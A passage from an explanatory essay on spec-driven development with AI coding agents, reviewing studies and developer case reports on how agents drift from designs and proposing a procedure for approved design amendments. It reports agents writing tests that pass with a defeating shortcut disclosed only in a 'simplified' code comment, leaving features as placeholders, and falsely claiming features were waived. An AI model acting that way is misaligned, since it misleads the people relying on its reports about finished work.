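Shafique, Miller and Heymann used a stricter workflow to rebuild ten Linux command-line programs in C. In Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, the specification was each program's published documentation, and the agents could not read the original source or run the original program. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. The finished programs ranged from about 400 to 19,600 lines. The work had five stages:

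1. An agent turns the documentation into a checklist, with one entry per documented behavior, and writes tests for each entry.
2. An agent writes an architecture and an implementation plan. A second agent criticizes both, and a person settles the points that the documentation leaves open.
3. An agent writes the code, one checklist item at a time, until the tests pass and it has either implemented or explicitly deferred every item.
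4. A fresh agent audits the program for conformance.
5. Another fresh agent looks for security defects. Any repair goes back through the fourth stage.

The conformance auditor hasn't seen the conversation in which the builder wrote the code. It reads the source, builds and runs the program, and compares it with the documentation, checklist, tests, architecture and plan. It then accepts the program, returns it to the builder with a list of faults, or refers an ambiguity to a person.

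This setup is close to ideal for catching drift, but it still missed a lot. The plan for `less`, a program for reading text one screen at a time, correctly said that several options needed incremental scrolling. The agents never built the scrolling, so the program accepted those options and ignored them. The program stored eleven options without ever using them, and these defects remained after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

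Auditors also reported faults that weren't there. One decided that `grep`, a text-search program, should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual says a negative limit means no limit. The builder made the change, and the next auditor reread the manual and had it reversed.

The result for `make`, which builds other software from source code, was worse. It passed all of the agents' tests and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and adding them took about another week. They conclude that the auditor's acceptance is not strong evidence that a program is complete.

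The study's fuzz testing results look much better for the agents. The researchers fed random and mutated inputs to the new programs and to the current human-written versions, and found 19 distinct crashes or hangs in the human-written versions and 5 in the agents' versions. However, a program can avoid crashes by doing less. The agents' version of `dash`, a command shell, avoided one crash by rejecting a construct that the original tries to process. Their file-transfer program avoided another by not supporting international text, and it silently discards non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt.

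Shafique and colleagues did no runs without the audit, and none in which the builder audited its own work in the same conversation. The repeated audits found many real defects that the builder had left, so they were probably useful. But we can't tell from the study how many of those defects more testing would have found, or whether the fresh context mattered. The nearest comparison is still Sion and April's, in which tests written in a fresh context caught more planted faults than the builder's own tests.

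### OSFoundry's check before review

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSFOUNDRY*, describe a workflow for operating-system code that puts a conformance check before the independent review. All of its agents work from a shared blueprint with two parts. The Specification describes the required behavior, the interfaces between modules, and the rules for code that runs at the same time. The Plan is less a list of steps than a boundary around the task. It states:

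- the goals, and the non-goals that must stay unchanged;
- which files or modules the agent may change;
- the observable results that count as success.

Four agents use the blueprint in turn. The first questions the developer, reads the existing code and writes the blueprint. The second writes the code, compares it with the Specification, and tests the success criteria by building and starting the operating system in an emulator. It repeats this until both checks pass. Once both pass, a third agent reviews the code independently. The fourth uses the review and the developer's comments to revise the blueprint, but it can't edit the code, so any correction has to go through the blueprint first.

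Zhang and colleagues compared OSFoundry with Codex on 11 recent bug fixes from the Linux kernel, using GPT-5.5 for both. OSFoundry completed nine, including all five that Codex completed. Even if the two were equally good, OSFoundry would have a one-in-sixteen chance of winning all four tasks on which they differed. A language model judged the patches that had no specific test.

The experiment compared two complete systems. OSFoundry had a blueprint, a conformance check, a reviewer and a library of operating-system knowledge, all of which Codex lacked, so the difference can't be credited to the check. Zhang and colleagues credit a different part in each of the three successes they discuss:

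- In a fix to error reporting, Codex corrected the reported location but also changed the type of error, which the task said to leave alone. OSFoundry's Plan listed the error type as a non-goal, and its patch changed only the location.
- In a fix to how the kernel handles security keys, OSFoundry's first version missed what happens when the same request is revoked twice. The code had passed the builder's own checks, and the reviewer found the omission.
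- In a fix to file-access notifications, the knowledge library supplied rules about when the code may skip an entry, and Codex got this wrong.

The second case is the best evidence for keeping an independent review after the builder's conformance check. But it is one case, and it does not show how many omissions the reviewer missed.

A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues does isolate the effect of the specification's form. Three models rewrote the 259 modules of a small teaching operating system. From the structured Specification, two of them produced versions that a GPT-5.4 judge considered equivalent to the original in every module, and the third, a smaller model, did so for 90.3% of modules. All three did worse with a prose description, even when they could also read the source code of related modules. However, an agent had derived the Specification from the working system, so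 it could contain details that a designer wouldn't know before anyone had written the code.

### Case reports by developers

Individual developers have also published accounts of what went wrong on their own projects. These accounts can show how a departure happens but not how often, because developers tend to write about striking failures and nobody counts the projects that went well.

Mann's *The Agentic Harness Problem* describes a project in which agents worked from a detailed specification for an animated demonstration of threshold signing, where several parties jointly create one digital signature. The agents built the opening scenes and some optional bonus scenes, but left scenes 5 to 11, which show the signing itself, as placeholders. They also wrote scenes 12 and 13, but the main program still treated those positions as placeholders, so the scenes would never have appeared. The signing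 function used only one party's key, which defeats the purpose of the demonstration, and the tests were written to pass with this behavior.

Mann doesn't say how he discovered these problems. He thinks they arose because agents worked on separate milestones and nobody checked that the central one had been assigned. If so, each agent may have done its own task faithfully, and the departure from the design happened when the work was divided. An agent mentioned the signing shortcut only in a code comment, which called it "simplified".

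Besides fixing the code, Mann changed the process. An automated check now keeps a milestone open until every scene leads to a real implementation and the program starts without crashing. The specification states which data one part must pass to another. Any placeholder blocks completion, and an agent that builds a scene must also connect it to the program. These rules fit the failure well, but Mann doesn't report whether they worked on a later project.

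In *Nineteen Features, Zero Architecture*, the blogger fffej deliberately removed people from the process. A script ran Codex in a loop to build a library that retries failed operations. In each round, the model chose a feature, wrote a specification for it and implemented it with tests. The script merged the work if the tests passed. After 19 features, the tests covered 80% of the lines, and there was 14 times as much test code as product code.

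A code-inspection tool then showed a growing number of unused parameters. The author read the code and found that nearly everything was in one class, whose constructor took 13 parameters. One test ran an empty operation and checked nothing, but still counted toward coverage. The author doesn't report any fixes, and doubts that showing the inspection warnings to the model would have helped.

The library had 19 small designs and no overall one, so every feature could have followed its own specification and passed a conformance check. Spec Kit also specifies features one at a time, so it carries the same risk unless the project-wide rules also cover the architecture.

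*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes how a developer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks asked agents to add GitLab support to a Mac application, using its existing GitHub code as the design. The GitHub code treats the access token as optional because public projects don't need one. One agent kept the token optional in the shared function that builds each request, but made it compulsory in all the wrapper functions that the rest of the application uses to make requests.

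The code compiled, and a quick look revealed nothing wrong. The mistake surfaced in the next step, when new code passed an optional token and the compiler rejected it. Asked to fix the error, the agent substituted an empty string wherever the token was missing. The code then compiled, but the empty string had a hidden meaning, and every call would have needed the same workaround. Doernenburg had to direct the agent to the proper fix, which was to add a question mark to the type in the function's declaration.

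So a mechanical check can expose a departure and still accept a repair that makes it permanent. Windsurf, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made this mistake in the summer of 2025. Doernenburg found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 later wrote better code. He calls the article an anecdote but believes the patterns are common.

### A wrong design, built faithfully

Comparing the code with a specification, an architecture or an example could in principle have revealed all of these departures, but not the mistake Zhu describes in *The Design Doc Was Wrong. AI Trusted It Anyway*. Claude wrote a design document with a formula for combining two stored numbers, and Zhu reviewed it. DeepSeek implemented the formula exactly, a review agent confirmed that the code matched the design, and Zhu approved the result. He then opened the simulator and saw 120,000 where the value should have been 1,200.

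Every check in this chain compared the code with the document, and the two agreed. Zhu now treats each formula in a design as unverified until someone has substituted real numbers and worked out the result by hand. This is sensible, but the expected answer must come from a source other than the formula. Hand checks can easily go wrong, as in Zhu's own worked example, where the numbers contradict the scaling he describes.

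The same thing happened in one of OSFoundry's two failures. The task was to resize a kernel table while other code was reading and changing it. The blueprint correctly required that resizing finish, but it allowed a locking method that can leave the old table unprotected while code is still reading it. The builder followed the blueprint and produced an incorrect patch. The reviewer and the refinement agent didn't fix it, even though the process included refining the blueprint.

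Asking the user about concrete examples is probably the easiest safeguard. The tool library's organizer might never notice the difference between "three loans" and "three tools" in a design document, but would answer immediately if the agent asked whether a member may take nine drills home in one loan.

### How much to specify

One drawback of writing everything down is the work of writing and reading it. The specification for Zhang and colleagues' small operating system is about 8,000 lines long, for about 13,000 lines of C, and a developer had to answer questions about it and inspect the result. In its launch post, GitHub concedes that reading "walls of text" is tedious and that a pile of Markdown files can be overwhelming. Many users of such tools already read only part of a specification, so each line of a longer one may get less scrutiny.

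People also learn what they want, and what is possible, while building. Shafique and colleagues devoted a stage to resolving ambiguities in advance, but many important ones appeared only when features interacted in the code. The programs in that study were decades old and had extensive manuals, so a new product would presumably leave more to discover during building.

Documents also go out of date. GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* says that every change should go through the specification first, and calls this the hardest discipline to sustain. marcelaldecoa's *The Living Spec* says that some teams never update the specification, while others change it after every test, often for reasons of taste, until nobody knows which version counts.

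Supporters of spec-driven development accept much of this and answer that teams should specify less at a time. Microsoft advises against running the full process for every change and against specifying too much early. GitHub tells teams with existing software to describe only the next change, not the whole system. This reduces the work, but the nineteen-feature library shows what can happen if nobody oversees the whole system.

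GitHub responds to the point about learning by saying that a team can update the specification, regenerate the plan and let the agent redo the work. Zhang and colleagues similarly changed their operating system's specification to add a graphical interface and three speed improvements, and each version still passed the original tests. Regenerating is easy for the agent, but a person still has to read the new plan, and something could be left out each time.

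GitHub suggests that a team choose one of three policies for stale documents. The team can keep each specification as a historical record, maintain it as a living contract and regenerate the rest, or feed discoveries from the code back into the documents and then reconcile them all. Keeping a historical record takes the least work because nobody has to update it, but it is safe only if later agents are told that it describes a past decision.

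A more detailed specification doesn't guarantee conformance either. Mann's was detailed, and the agents still left out the central part. It makes sense to specify in detail the commitments that are hard to see from outside and would cause serious problems if the agents got them wrong, such as how data is stored or who may access it, and to leave the rest open.

### When the agent has to depart from the design

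Even a good design will sometimes prove impossible or clearly harmful to follow. The agent then needs a way to change the plan and record the change, rather than drift from the design. Some of the four steps below have more evidence behind them than others, and none of these studies tests the whole procedure.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop, and look for an option that keeps the commitment | Experimental support for reconsidering; one case of an agent stopping |
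| 2. State the reason where the owner will see it | Case reports only |
| 3. Amend the design, with the owner's approval | Case reports, and observations of how documents go stale |
| 4. Continue from the amended design and check the code against it | Experimental support for repeating the plan; indirect support for a fresh check |

The agent should stop before it writes code that breaks the commitment, because the departure may be unnecessary. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, agents solved more tasks when they had to reconsider doubtful choices before coding, but asking them directly about those choices didn't help. An instruction to "reconsider any departures" may therefore help less than that improvement suggests.

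Agents can stop when a workflow tells them to. Shafique and colleagues asked an agent to replace the search-pattern library in `ptx`, an indexing program. The agent found that the new library didn't support a syntax that two options required, and it raised the conflict with a person instead of quietly dropping the options. But agents in the same project often claimed that someone had waived a feature when nobody had. The workflow should reject any waiver that isn't in the design.

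The reason has to reach someone who can act on it. Mann's agent explained its shortcut in a code comment, and Grabowski's explained a broken rule in prose that the gate didn't read. In the tool library, suppose the agent finds that the `store` module makes searches too slow. It could propose this amendment:

> Commitment 1: All database access goes through `store`, except that the search page may read the list of tools directly.
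> Reason: A search took 4 seconds through `store` and 0.3 seconds directly. Caching the list didn't help.
> Cost: A change of database will also require changes to the search page.
> Approved by: (the organizer)

The entry gives the evidence, the alternative the agent tried and what the owner would lose. The organizer may decide that four seconds is acceptable. Until then, the agent can work on parts that don't depend on that decision. No experiment compares amendments that need approval with ones that don't.

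Once the organizer agrees, the design, the plan and any automated rule about database access should change together with the code. In Ghimire and Damian's data, outdated descriptions not corrected in the same commit as the code tended to stay wrong.

The agent should reread the amended design before continuing. Reminders of the plan helped the agents in Liu and colleagues' study, although that plan was short and generic. At the end, a reviewer that didn't write the code should check it against each of the amended commitments. For the commitment discussed here, the reviewer would confirm that the search page only reads the list of tools and that every other page still uses `store`, since an exception approved for one page can easily spread to others.
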